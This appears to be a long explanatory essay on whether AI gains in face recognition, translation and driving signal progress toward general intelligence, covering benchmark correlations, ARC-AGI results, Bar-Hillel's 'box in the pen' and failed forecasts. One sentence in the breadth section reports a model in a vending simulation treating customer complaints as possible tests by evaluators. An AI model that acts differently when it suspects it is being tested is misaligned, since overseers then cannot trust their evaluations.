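Driving systems now use general models as a starting point for training and as one component among several. They still misinterpret scenes in ways that one might hope world knowledge would prevent. The cars that drove into closed freeway lanes in November 2026 were Waymo's, and Waymo had added Gemini a year earlier. Nobody outside Waymo knows whether the Gemini-based component processed those scenes, or whether its output came too late or was wrong.

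### Do scores on different tests rise together?

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, and proposed that a single general ability explained this. Researchers now ask whether the same is true of AI models. If models that are better at mathematics are also better at unrelated tasks, they may have more of one underlying ability.

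Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks in this way, using rank correlation, which is 1 if two benchmarks rank the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed. The median correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. For pairs from different categories it was 0.68, only a little lower than the 0.79 for pairs from the same category.

The scores in this table are invented, and they show how such a result can mislead.

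| Model | Training compute | Mathematics | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 unit | 20 | 44 |
| B | 1 unit | 25 | 40 |
| C | 1 unit | 30 | 42 |
| D | 100 units | 70 | 82 |
| E | 100 units | 75 | 84 |
| F | 100 units | 80 | 80 |

The rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n* × (*n*² − 1))

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's ranks on the two tests. Model A is last in mathematics and fourth in translation, so its *d* is 2. Over all six models the squares add up to 12, and ρ is 1 − 72/210, or 0.66. Among A, B and C alone, ρ is −0.5, and it is −0.5 again among D, E and F. At equal compute, the models that are better at mathematics tend to be worse at translation. The strong overall correlation exists only because three of the models had a hundred times more compute, which raised both scores.

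A more elaborate method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for as much as possible of the differences between models. In the invented table, with both tests put on the same scale, one factor would account for 99% of the differences, and that factor would be training compute.

Real models differ in the same way. They also differ in age, and newer ones have better data and algorithms. Epoch AI itself warns that benchmarks covering a long period show higher correlations, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. A fairer test would compare models of the same year and similar compute, but few exist and developers rarely publish how much compute they used.

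Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a principal component analysis of real scores that found one large component and a second that was borderline significant. Models that scored high on the second, called "Claudiness" after Anthropic's Claude models, were good at long tasks with tools but worse at vision and mathematics. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts two studies from 2023, one of which found a single factor while the other found three: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. Its explanation is that an analysis can find only the abilities its tests cover, and nobody has yet assembled a set of tests for AI as complete as the one psychologists took decades to build for people.

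Epoch AI's index can't show whether a single factor explains the correlation between benchmark scores, because it assumes one from the start. It gives each model a single number, and Epoch AI fits a curve for each benchmark that converts this number into an expected score. Ho and colleagues, who developed the method, chose it as the simplest framework that might work. The index predicts scores well, so it is useful for comparing models whatever causes the correlation.

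All of these studies also leave out narrow systems. A face recogniser can't take a mathematics test, so it isn't in the data. If the data included a face-matching test and scored the recogniser zero on everything else, the recogniser would come first on that test and last on the others, which would lower the correlations between face matching and the rest. The finding that general models improve on many tests at once is solid, but it comes from models that developers had already built to be broad.

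### Tests of unfamiliar tasks

Chollet's definition requires a different experiment, which gives a system a task it can't have practised and measures how quickly it learns. He designed the ARC-AGI tests to do this. He co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation in 2024 to run them, and it keeps the puzzles used for scoring off the public internet.

An ARC-AGI-2 puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. The test-taker must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People averaged about 60%. When Chollet and colleagues described the test in May 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 3%. By December 2025, the best commercial model had reached 37.6%, according to ARC Prize. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-5.6 at 92.5% in July 2026 and GPT-6.2 at 95.8% in November.

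ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. Taking many actions lowers the score, even if the player wins. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the score for a level is

score = (human actions / AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1

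The human baseline is the number of actions taken by the second-best of ten first-time players. If that player needed 10 actions and the model needs 20, the model scores 25%. People solved all 135 games. In March 2026 the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.37%.

The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes how ARC Prize then analysed 160 games played by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to see how the models were failing. Often a model noticed what single actions did but never worked out how they fit together. In one game, Opus 4.7 learned early that one control turned a bucket and another poured paint, but not that it had to line up the bucket before pouring. The models also mistook new games for ones in their training data. GPT-5.5 took a game about combining keys for Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out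 bricks. As with Gato and Boxing, earlier experience made the model worse at the new game.

Four months after that analysis, GPT-6 Astra did far better, though how much better varied between ARC Prize's two test setups. Between moves, the standard setup keeps only the notes the model chooses to write down. The adapted setup, which ARC Prize calls the provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses a long game into a shorter record.

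| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

Most of these figures come from ARC Prize's December results, as reported in Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). When Fable 5.2 was released in November, its verified standard score was 79%, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. ARC Prize reports that Astra scored 96.7% on the adapted setup with extended reasoning turned off, against 35.2% on the standard one. In these games, losing track of earlier thinking evidently lowered the model's score more than thinking too little did.

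Whether the adapted score is fair depends on where the extra software came from. If someone who knows a game writes software to play it, the score partly measures that person's knowledge. ARC Prize and Duke University gave Opus 4.6 hand-made software for one known game, and it scored 97.1% on that game but 0% on an unfamiliar one. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rules out such software but accepts general-purpose settings that the provider did not develop for the test and that every customer can use. By that rule, the adapted scores count. They are also better for comparing models with people, who remember their own reasoning, but the standard scores are better for comparing different companies' models.

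Astra also learned the games in few moves. With the adapter, it took fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to keep distinguishing people from machines. Under Chollet's definition, this result is much stronger evidence of progress toward general intelligence than another point on a translation benchmark.

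The count of actions leaves out the model's internal computation, though, and the run that produced this comparison cost $17,332. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game plus $5 for each one they finished, so one person finishing all 135 games would have cost about $2,400, and Astra's run covered only some of them. The count also leaves out what the model learned beforehand. People start with years of experience too, but far less than the text and images a large model trains on.

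Keeping the games hidden stops developers from training on the answers, but they can still train on thousands of similar games. *Results* gives some reason to think that skill on these tests is less general than it looks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 83.9% and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, but 72.4% and 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. Differences in setup may explain some of that gap, but a model can do well on the ARC-AGI-2 grids and still score close to zero on the ARC-AGI-3 games.

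Small specialised systems also do well on the grid puzzles. In the foundation's 2026 contest, which bars internet access, Yi-Chia Chen's team scored 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2 with open-source AI. The winning score a year earlier was 24%. Faisal reports that a network with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.7% on the public leaderboard, far above o3's 3%, though it is much too small to hold broad knowledge. A test meant to detect general ability is therefore, in part, a task that engineers can build specialised systems for.

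ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. The games in ARC-AGI-3 have fixed rules, a definite goal and no randomness. Neither setup changes the model's parameters, so the model loses what it works out in one game once the record of that game is deleted. Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-5 at zero on such lasting memory, and ARC-AGI-3 does not test it. The foundation plans a successor for early 2027 that will require new ideas rather than the discovery of existing rules.

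### Breadth and failure in 2026

Evidence of breadth now comes from more than puzzles. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a test of computer security skills. The model also set records for operating a computer and browsing the web. A mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. According to Mowshowitz, a team of 1,000 copies of Fable 5.2 took 30 hours to write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that a computer can check line by line.

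The same models fail at tasks that a person with far less knowledge could manage. In Vending-Bench, a simulation of running a small vending business, Fable 5.2 paid 40% more for its stock than earlier models did and kept poor track of its own actions. It also treated customer complaints as possible traps set by the testers, which had some basis because the business was simulated. On a benchmark of long legal assignments, Fable 5.2 completed 7.2% of them and Astra completed 8.6%.

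Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes Anthropic's own report on a trial in which teams used the less restricted version of the model for biology research. Most participants working on viruses that infect bacteria said they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed without the model. Anthropic still found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing barely relevant papers and overrating the novelty of small variations. No report from the trial scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Tasks with a definite answer that a program can check are largely solved, and the failures are concentrated in tasks that require judging what matters.

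### What faces, translation and driving add

Someone who knows all this should hardly change their opinion when the face recognition miss rate on mugshots drops again, because that drop is nearly as likely whether or not machines are approaching general intelligence. The same news deserved more attention a decade ago, when most of the evidence came from narrow systems.

The three technologies are now more useful for showing how far a general model's abilities reach. General models took over translation first, and their training text already contained most of what translators need. Face matching requires fine distinctions at very strict thresholds, which a model that answers in words is poorly suited to make, and some developers have deliberately blocked this use. Driving requires answers within a fraction of a second, based on data from sensors that general models have rarely trained on.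 None of these obstacles looks permanent, but each has held up models that can prove theorems, so success at theorems is a poor guide to when a model will be able to do an ordinary job.

Driving also tests a system in ways the ARC games don't, because the rules are incomplete, other people are unpredictable, and a mistake can't be undone by restarting. A general model that learned to drive from a few dozen hours of practice, as a teenager does, and then matched Waymo's crash record would be strong evidence of general intelligence under all three definitions that count learning. EMMA is far from that, because it needed Waymo's driving data.

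The closest result so far is in robotics. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 did better than most specialized robot-control systems on RoboDojo, a simulation in which the model controls a two-armed robot from camera images. It also reports that the model has become much better at physical tasks it wasn't explicitly trained on. Unlike driving, RoboDojo involves no traffic, and mistakes can't hurt anyone.

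## Arguments about whether progress on single tasks leads to general intelligence

People who see face recognition, translation and driving as steps toward human-level general intelligence seldom spell out their reasoning. Written as numbered premises, it looks like this:

1. Machines have become much better at many unlike tasks, including matching faces, translating and driving.
2. One cause explains most of the improvement: engineers train larger neural networks on more data with more compute.
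3. The same cause also raises general ability, which is the ability to do, or learn to do, most of what people can.
4. Therefore the gains on single tasks are signs of progress toward human-level general intelligence.

### Have machines improved at many unlike tasks?

Tests on hidden photographs, blind ratings of translations and crash reports for self-driving cars are hard to game, and all of them show large gains. But Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, warns that a test can measure less than its name suggests. She borrows the phrase "wishful mnemonics" from the AI researcher Drew McDermott, who complained in 1976 that a programmer who names a piece of code UNDERSTAND may come to believe that it understands. Mitchell thinks researchers do the same with benchmarks. By 2021, programs had outscored people on tests named for reading comprehension and question answering, partly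 by picking up statistical shortcuts, but were still far from having those abilities in general.

The weaker part of the premise is that the tasks are unlike. Although people see little in common between matching faces and driving, both offer engineers millions of examples, an error that a program can compute, and rules that hardly change from year to year. Researchers tried neural networks on these tasks partly for those reasons. The successes are therefore not a random sample of what people do, and their number is weaker evidence about the remaining tasks than it seems.

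### Does one cause explain most of it?

Compute and accuracy rose together in all three fields, and experiments on language and driving confirm that more compute reduces errors. Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" is the best-known general statement of this idea. But compute is only one cause of the progress. Face recognition also needed photographs of millions of people, and Waymo's cars rely on lasers, detailed maps and remote helpers.

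Some evidence suggests that scale does not help every ability equally. *KidVis* (2026) tested general models on elementary visual tasks that young children can do. The models did much worse than people, and adding parameters did not bring proportional improvement. This lack of proportional improvement does not count strongly against the premise, because scaling laws predict that each equal step in accuracy will need a multiple of the previous compute. Stronger evidence would require larger models to show no gain at all over a wide range of sizes.

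### Does the same cause raise general ability?

Even if compute improves both single skills and general ability, the single skills may add little evidence. A wet spring makes both wheat and weeds grow. Someone who sees tall wheat can guess that it rained, and so that the weeds are probably tall too. Someone with a rain gauge already knows about the rain and learns nothing more about the weeds by looking at the wheat. With *S* for the gains on single tasks, *C* for the growth in compute and *G* for a gain in general ability, the same reasoning gives

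P(*G* given *S* and *C*) = P(*G* given *C*)

Researchers can estimate fairly well how much compute has grown, but the equation holds exactly only if they also know how strongly compute affects each kind of ability. They did not know this in 2012, so AlexNet's victory taught them a lot about what compute could do, whereas a similar result now would teach them very little.

The premise therefore needs direct evidence about general ability, and for years that evidence was against it. In MIT Technology Review's *Progress in AI isn't as Impressive as You Might Think* (2017), the economist Erik Brynjolfsson praised the advances in image and speech recognition. But the systems could do little else and could not adapt if the task changed slightly. Face recognisers still have these limits, whereas general models can translate, write programs and learn unfamiliar games. The best support for the premise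 comes from language models, whose training task is broad. Of the three technologies, only translation now depends mainly on them.

### The first-step fallacy

Mitchell's main objection is that narrow and general intelligence do not lie on one continuum. She takes it from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of early AI. Dreyfus used Yehoshua Bar-Hillel's term "first-step fallacy" for the belief that any improvement in a program, however trivial, counts as progress toward AI. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this belief to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon.

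In one sense the monkey does make progress, because at the top of a 10-metre tree it is 10 metres closer to the moon, which is about 384,000 kilometres away. A taller tree would bring it closer still, and a chart of its altitude would show steady improvement. But trees stop growing, which the chart does not show, and landing on the moon takes a rocket, which starts from the ground.

The objection is logically correct, since a falling error rate does not show that the method can reach the goal or that it will fail.

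One reply is that some later steps used the same methods as the first ones. Mitchell lists three systems that people had described as first steps: IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, its quiz-show program Watson, and OpenAI's GPT-3. Deep Blue's special chess chips play no part in today's general models, and Watson never became the general system that IBM advertised. But GPT-3 was a step toward broader ability. It was an early version of the models that now solve research problems in mathematics, and OpenAI developed those models largely by extending the same approach.

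Translation is an even stronger example of work on a single task leading to general models. Google researchers designed the Transformer for translation, and that network design made general models possible. The method carried over to other tasks, but its higher BLEU scores on English-to-German translation would have been much the same if it had been useless for everything else.

One limit of this reply is that people can identify the successful first steps only in hindsight. In 1997, Deep Blue looked at least as promising as neural networks did. Another limit is that the reply shows a path from translation only to today's general models, which may not themselves lead to human-level general intelligence.

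Critics can repeat that last point after every advance, so it is testable only when they name the obstacle. Machines have since overcome some of the named obstacles. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, mocked Dreyfus for suggesting that a computer-controlled arm could not reasonably be expected to move fast enough for ping-pong. In 2024 a Google DeepMind robot won 13 of 29 table tennis matches against people of varying skill.

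Dreyfus's more serious candidate was common sense. He aimed this criticism at programs built from explicit rules, and argued that people grasp a situation as a whole instead of working through rules about it. Neural networks don't use hand-written rules either, so part of his case does not apply to them. That does not settle whether they have acquired common sense, which translation has been used to test since 1960.

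### Tasks that seem to need general intelligence

Another argument for "yes" is that if a task is impossible without general understanding, a machine that does it must have that understanding. This argument does not depend on a common cause. Such tasks are usually called "AI-complete", and LessWrong's *AI-complete* cites translation as a common example because understanding arbitrary language seems to require broad knowledge.

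The computer scientist Fanya Montalvo coined the term "AI-complete" by analogy with "NP-complete", which describes the hardest problems in a large class. Computer scientists can prove that every problem in the class converts quickly into any NP-complete one, so a fast method for one NP-complete problem would give a fast method for the whole class. Nobody has a comparable proof for AI-complete tasks, and no procedure converts a task such as running a shop into a passage to translate.

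Almost any question of fact can be turned into a translation problem. To translate "The author of *Frankenstein* arrived late" into Czech, for example, a translator has to choose between masculine and feminine forms, and so has to know that the author was a woman. A system that never mistranslated anything would therefore have to be able to answer almost any question of fact.

However, translating ordinary texts rarely requires answering hard questions. Similarly, many instances of NP-complete problems that come up in practice are easy, even though the worst ones are not. Perfect translation may well be AI-complete while good translation of news articles is not. That would explain how translation engines became useful to millions of people without becoming generally intelligent.

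### The box in the pen

The classic example comes from *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1960). In a short text, a boy called John looks for his toy box and finally finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen." Bar-Hillel assumed that "pen" has only two meanings, a writing tool and an enclosure where small children play. He claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to pick the enclosure, as every competent reader does automatically.

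The reader knows that a container has to be larger than what it contains. A toy box is perhaps 40 centimetres wide, a writing pen about one centimetre and a playpen a metre or more, so the box can only be in a playpen. Dictionaries do not list these sizes, and no rule of grammar depends on them.

The mathematician Warren Weaver suggested in 1949 that a program could determine a word's meaning from enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel replied that this works for intelligent readers, who bring their own knowledge to those words. He compared "The pen was in the inkstand" with "The inkstand was in the pen". In the first sentence "pen" means a writing tool, and in the second it means an enclosure. Both sentences contain the same words, so a program that only checks which words occur near "pen" must give it the same meaning in both.

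Colleagues asked Bar-Hillel why engineers could not simply give the machine the missing knowledge. He answered that it would need a "universal encyclopedia", an idea he called "surely utterly chimerical". Even that would not be enough, because people infer facts that nobody has written down. Someone who knows that a room has eight chairs also knows that it has more than five and fewer than nine. Bar-Hillel concluded that good translation would always need a human editor. He admitted that he did not know how often sentences that need this kind of knowledge occur, and thought that whole scientific articles might contain none.

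Bar-Hillel's sentence was harder for people than he made it sound. At the Cambridge Language Research Unit, Ellis (1959), in *Human Translateability Test*, read it without the story to eight people. They asked what sort of pen it was, and one wondered whether it meant a penitentiary. One said of the inkstand sentence that an inkstand cannot possibly be in a pen. The right reading depends on the story about John as well as on the sizes of the objects. Masterman (1959) answered Bar-Hillel by setting a lower goal, "reasonably idiomatic" translation without human help, and argued that machines could reach it.

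### How machines handle such sentences now

A 2020 test suite named after the example contains 1,200 Chinese sentences, each with one correct and one incorrect English translation (He, Wang and colleagues, *The Box is in the Pen*, posted online in 2025). The sentences come in pairs that share an ambiguous expression but need different translations of it. For example, *gongguan* means an attack when soldiers do it to an enemy's building and research when engineers do it to a technical problem. The best of the early neural translation networks tested was right 60.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

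Later work suggests that translation systems had lacked general knowledge. Liu, Wang and colleagues found in *Revisiting Commonsense Reasoning in Machine Translation* that translation networks became better at common sense when they included knowledge from broad language training. *New Trends for Modern Machine Translation with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports no significant difference between four general models' automatic scores on the 2020 sentences, though these scores sometimes penalised a better translation for using different words from the reference.

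Models that reason at length before answering did not always do better than ordinary models. According to *Evaluating o1-Like LLMs* (2025), OpenAI's o1 beat GPT-4o on ambiguous words, but ordinary models beat the reasoning models on sentences with an ambiguous structure, where the reasoning models tended to invent missing context.

Farrell (2024), in *You, human*, tested machine translation of Bar-Hillel's own passage into Italian. GPT-4 translated "pen" as *penna*, the writing tool. Google Translate and DeepL, two dedicated translation engines, chose *recinto*, an enclosure such as a sheep pen. Farrell, a professional translator, accepts *recinto* because John, the boy in the passage, might live on a farm, but does not think the choice shows that the engines know anything about sizes.

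*Language models imply world models* (2026), a post on the blog The Universe of Discourse, describes asking Anthropic's Claude in February 2026 what "pen" means in the sentence. Claude chose a playpen or animal pen because, it said, a box would not fit inside a writing pen. The sentence has been famous for decades, so Claude may have learned the answer from its training text. The post therefore also tested a new question, "what suit was the king", and Claude chose the suit of a playing card. When told that this question might be a translation from German, Claude noted that German card players use the word for "colour" to mean a suit. Its judgements of grammar were less reliable.

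### What the right answer shows

Bar-Hillel was wrong that no imaginable program could choose the right meaning in this passage. Three conclusions about understanding remain possible, and each seems right about a different part of the evidence.

The task may have needed less understanding than he thought. A program trained on enough text may learn that "pen" near "toy" and "little" usually means an enclosure, without any information about the sizes of objects. This plausibly explains Google Translate's success in 2024, since nothing else it does suggests knowledge of objects. His inkstand pair is a better test than the famous sentence, because word counts alone cannot tell the pair apart.

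The systems may also understand more than critics allow. The Universe of Discourse argues that coherent speech probably requires a model of much of the world, and that Claude therefore probably has one. The encyclopedia that Bar-Hillel thought impossible now exists online, and language models train on it. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) goes further and argues that these models meet the conditions for understanding language. Centrone, Perini Brogi and Reifberger (2024), in *Machine Translation*, argue more cautiously that the models' success at translation calls Dreyfus's criticism into question, at least if behaviour is the test.

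There is also good evidence that machine translation is still unsolved. The best models recently translated two male nurses as women because they did not infer the nurses' sex from the mention of a men's record. Farrell found a similar gap when GPT-4 repeatedly failed to translate the Italian film title *Brian di Nazareth* as *Monty Python's Life of Brian*. A translator cannot work out that title from the words alone and has to know what the Italian distributor called the film.

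Bar-Hillel warned of an "80% fallacy", in which people who have done 80% of a job assume that the last 20% will take a quarter of the effort already spent, when it will take many times as much. Waymo's trouble with closed lanes and school buses fits this warning. This objection differs from the one about the monkey in the tree, whose method can never reach its goal. Here the method may be right, and people may only have underestimated the work that remains.

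### Moravec's paradox

Progress on some tasks may be more informative than progress on others. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec suggested that some tasks are much harder for machines than people expect. He wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that it was "difficult or impossible" to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He attributed this to evolution. Animals have refined seeing and moving over hundreds of millions of years, so people do both without noticing the effort. Deliberate reasoning is recent, and feels difficult because people are not yet good at it.

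If Moravec was right, mathematics was never the main obstacle to human-level general intelligence, and a machine that proves theorems could still be far from matching a toddler. Face recognition and driving would then be more important achievements than theorem proving. They would also give some support to the view that machines are moving toward general intelligence, because machines would have begun to master the abilities that took evolution longest to build.

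*Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, an essay written before the mathematics results of autumn 2026, argues that nobody has tested the paradox on a fair sample of tasks, because researchers pay attention to only two of the four kinds of task in this table.

| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | judging how bright an image is, playing tic-tac-toe | playing football |
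| Hard for people | searching the web | predicting share prices, reading undeciphered scripts |

Tasks that are easy for both people and machines are too trivial to discuss, and those that are hard for both are too hopeless. Someone who ignores both groups will find that what is easy for people is hard for machines. The essay also points out that people used to cite computer vision as an example of the paradox, but stopped after neural networks broke through around 2012.

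The results of 2026 support one half of Moravec's claim, that machines would master reasoning before physical skills. A mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis before anyone had built a robot that could reliably climb any given staircase. But Moravec also expected reasoning to need less computation than perception. He had in mind programs that followed rules of logic on the small computers of his time, whereas the models that now do mathematics are among the largest ever trained. Face recognition, which he would have classed as perception, reached expert level eight years earlier with far smaller networks. Mathematics therefore took more computation than face recognition, the opposite of what he expected.

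The essay offers a better explanation, that machines improve quickly where they can get fast, accurate feedback on millions of attempts. A program can check a formal proof line by line, but no program can check a legal argument or a business plan that way, and a driving mistake can take months to show up in crash statistics. The essay used this idea to argue that superhuman reasoning is a myth. That conclusion looks too strong after the mathematics results, at least for problems with checkable answers.

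The paradox holds up best for movement. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026) reports that when the robotics researchers Scott Kuindersma and Jonathan Hurst were asked whether two leading humanoid robots could handle any stairs or doorway, neither said yes. One reason is that most current robots learn which positions to move through but not how hard to push. An ordinary egg and a steel one have the same shape, but a robot has to grip them differently, and videos of people picking up eggs don't show the force. Robots often compensate by moving slowly. Since then, general models have got better at controlling simulated robot arms, but staircases and doors in real buildings vary much more than those simulations.

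Machine perception is also less complete than the success of face recognition suggests. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *An Exam for Active Observers*, built a test of tasks that need repeated looking, such as following a tangled rope from one end to the other or counting the fabric patches whose outlines exactly match a template. The positions and shapes are irregular, so a model cannot describe the picture once in words and reason from the description. Twenty scattered dots, for instance, have 190 pairwise relations. Three people averaged 96.1% on the 85 items. GPT-5.5 did best of the six models, with 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%.

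Agents that could write their own image-analysis programs did better, scoring between 24.7% and 50.6%. They often failed to detect errors in those programs, because checking the results also requires looking carefully. The test has only five items per task, and Zhang and colleagues ran it before GPT-6 Astra came out, so the exact gap may be out of date. Still, models that led most reasoning and coding rankings in mid-2026 could not do a task that almost anyone can do with a finger on the page.

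Some people do not think such gaps matter. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) argues that a system can be intelligent without any physical intuition. This is reasonable if general intelligence means mental work, as it does in the definitions of Morris and colleagues and of Hendrycks and colleagues. But tracing a rope in a photograph is mental work too, and a robot fails on the stairs partly because it does not correctly predict what will happen when its foot lands.

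### Skill and the ability to learn

The objection from Chollet, that developers can buy skill with data and compute, would remain even if machines had no weak spots. He also turned his definition of intelligence into a formula, which takes account of how different the test is from the system's experience. In simplified form, for tasks on which the system reaches a required level of skill,

intelligence = average over tasks of [difficulty of generalising / (built-in knowledge + experience)]

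The difficulty of generalising is zero if the training already contains the answers to the test, and close to 1 if the training helps very little. Suppose two systems drive equally well on unfamiliar roads, each with a difficulty of 0.6 and 2 units of built-in knowledge. The score is the difficulty divided by the sum of built-in knowledge and experience, so if one system had 1 unit of experience and the other had 10, they would score 0.6/3 = 0.2 and 0.6/12 = 0.05. A system that had stored the right action for every test situation would score zero, however well it drove.

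The formula is hard to use because nobody can precisely measure the built-in knowledge of a person or a large model. To work around this, Chollet created the ARC puzzles, which draw only on basic knowledge that nearly everyone has, such as counting and the idea of an object. Aguilera Briones warns that such a test may end up measuring skill at one class of abstract puzzle. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but questions whether everything people mean by the word reduces to it.

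Defenders of the breadth argument reply that developers can train a system for any particular skill but not for every skill separately. If examiners draw tasks at random from everything people do, after training has finished, developers cannot know which ones to prepare for. A system that can do only 95% of those tasks has a chance of just under 5% (0.95^59) of passing 59 random ones in a row. Passing all 59 would therefore be good evidence that a system can do at least 95% of them, however much training it needed.

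This reply would hold for a test of that kind, but nobody has run one. Existing benchmarks are collections of tasks that somebody found interesting and easy to score, and developers know most of the tasks in advance. General models still fail at many long assignments, such as legal work. A random sample of today's tasks also would not show whether a system can learn a job that nobody has invented yet. Human workers regularly learn newly invented jobs, and the learning-based definition of human-level general intelligence requires this ability.

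*Continual-ARC* (2026) proposes a test of part of what is missing, the ability to keep learning across tasks. ARC puzzles measure learning within a single episode. The proposal arranges them in a long stream, and a system may keep notes, memories or changed parameters from one puzzle to the next. Each score depends on how much of a fixed allowance of feedback the system uses before it succeeds. A system that learns from experience should need less feedback as the stream goes on, even if it started with no more skill than its rivals.

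### What each side's case depends on

The case for "yes" depends on the premise that more compute and data raise general ability as well as single skills. The evidence for this comes mainly from general models, so leaving out face recognition and driving would weaken the argument very little. Advocates who rely on AI-completeness need the premise that machines have improved in its strongest form, which requires a machine that has completely solved an AI-complete task. The sentences and road scenes that the best systems still get wrong count directly against their argument.

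Critics can accept that machines have improved at many tasks and that compute explains most of the improvement. But they have to deny that compute will also raise general ability to the human level, which means they must hold that scale will not supply some necessary ability. Dreyfus and Mitchell proposed common sense, and current failures suggest others, such as looking repeatedly, controlling force and retaining what has been learned. Chollet disputes the same premise, but his objection depends on whether "general ability" means a wide range of skills or the ability to acquire new ones efficiently.

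## Forecasts and expert surveys: what past predictions show

Since the 1950s, people have used early successes in translation or driving to predict what machines would do next. Many of the dates they gave have passed, so their reasoning can be checked against what happened.

### Translation in 1954

On 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed reporters in New York a computer that translated more than sixty Russian sentences into English. The program had a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules (Hutchins 2004, *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*). One of the front-page stories Hutchins collected, from the New York Herald Tribune, called the machine a huge electronic "brain". Some participants said machine translation would be solved within three to five years, according to History of Information, and governments began to pay for research.

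The team had chosen the sentences and written the rules to fit each other, and no word in the dictionary had more than two possible translations. The demonstration therefore could not show how well the method would translate other sentences. NIST tests face recognition on photographs hidden from developers, but nobody ran a similar test of the translation system in 1954. Each new kind of text needed more words, more meanings per word and more rules, and the rules increasingly conflicted.

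By 1964 the American agencies that funded machine translation research had doubts about it and set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC). Its 1966 report found that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation and cost twice as much. The committee saw "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation", and most American funding stopped for more than a decade.

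ALPAC was right about the methods of the time, although rule-based programs did become useful where the language was restricted enough. METEO, for example, translated Canadian weather bulletins starting in 1977. The optimists were wrong by decades. Machines first scored above commissioned human translations in most language pairs of a careful blind contest in 2025, 71 years after the 1954 demonstration, using methods that owed almost nothing to its six rules.

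### The dates for driverless cars

The people who forecast driverless cars had much better demonstrations. Google's prototypes had already driven long distances on public roads when most of these forecasters gave their dates.

| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, Tesla | 2015 | "Complete autonomy" by 2017 | The cars Tesla sells still need a driver's supervision |
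| Musk | 2017 | Owners can sleep in their cars in about two years | They still can't |
| Musk | 2019 | A million Teslas that nobody needs to watch, in 2020 | None in 2020 |
| Chris Urmson, Aurora | 2018 | Tens of thousands of driverless vehicles by 2020 or 2021 | Waymo, the largest American service, had about 3,900 cars in mid-2026 |
| Urmson | 2019 | Small deployments within five years, then decades of spread | Small deployments came on time |
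| Rodney Brooks | 2018 | Taxis that pick up and drop off anywhere in part of a major city, no earlier than 2032 | Waymo offered something close to this in San Francisco in 2024 |

*Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) lists 20 forecasts about self-driving cars that executives made up to 2017. Eighteen had come due by the end of 2025, and by Brooks's count none had come true. He uses a strict definition of driverless that excludes cars that can call a remote helper. But promises of cars that anyone could buy, or that could drive anywhere, failed under any definition.

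Musk had an obvious interest in predicting that self-driving cars would arrive soon, but Urmson's early optimism is harder to dismiss. He led Google's self-driving project before it became Waymo, and he once hoped that by 2020 his son would not need a driving licence. He was optimistic partly because most miles are easy, so a car that handles them looks nearly finished. Brooks told a reader in 2019 that "average case performance does not include edge case performance". Waymo's later trouble with school buses and closed freeway lanes is consistent with that remark.

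### From slow cars to slow general intelligence

In May 2019 Brooks, in *AGI Has Been Delayed*, used the slow progress of driverless cars to predict slow progress in AI as a whole. By then Urmson was saying that driverless cars would spread "over the next 30 to 50 years". Brooks reasoned that a machine with human-level general intelligence must be able to drive, as people can, whereas a machine that drives need not have general intelligence. In symbols, if *D* is the year in which machines can first drive anywhere a person can, and *G* is the year in which they reach human-level general intelligence, then

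*G* ≥ *D*

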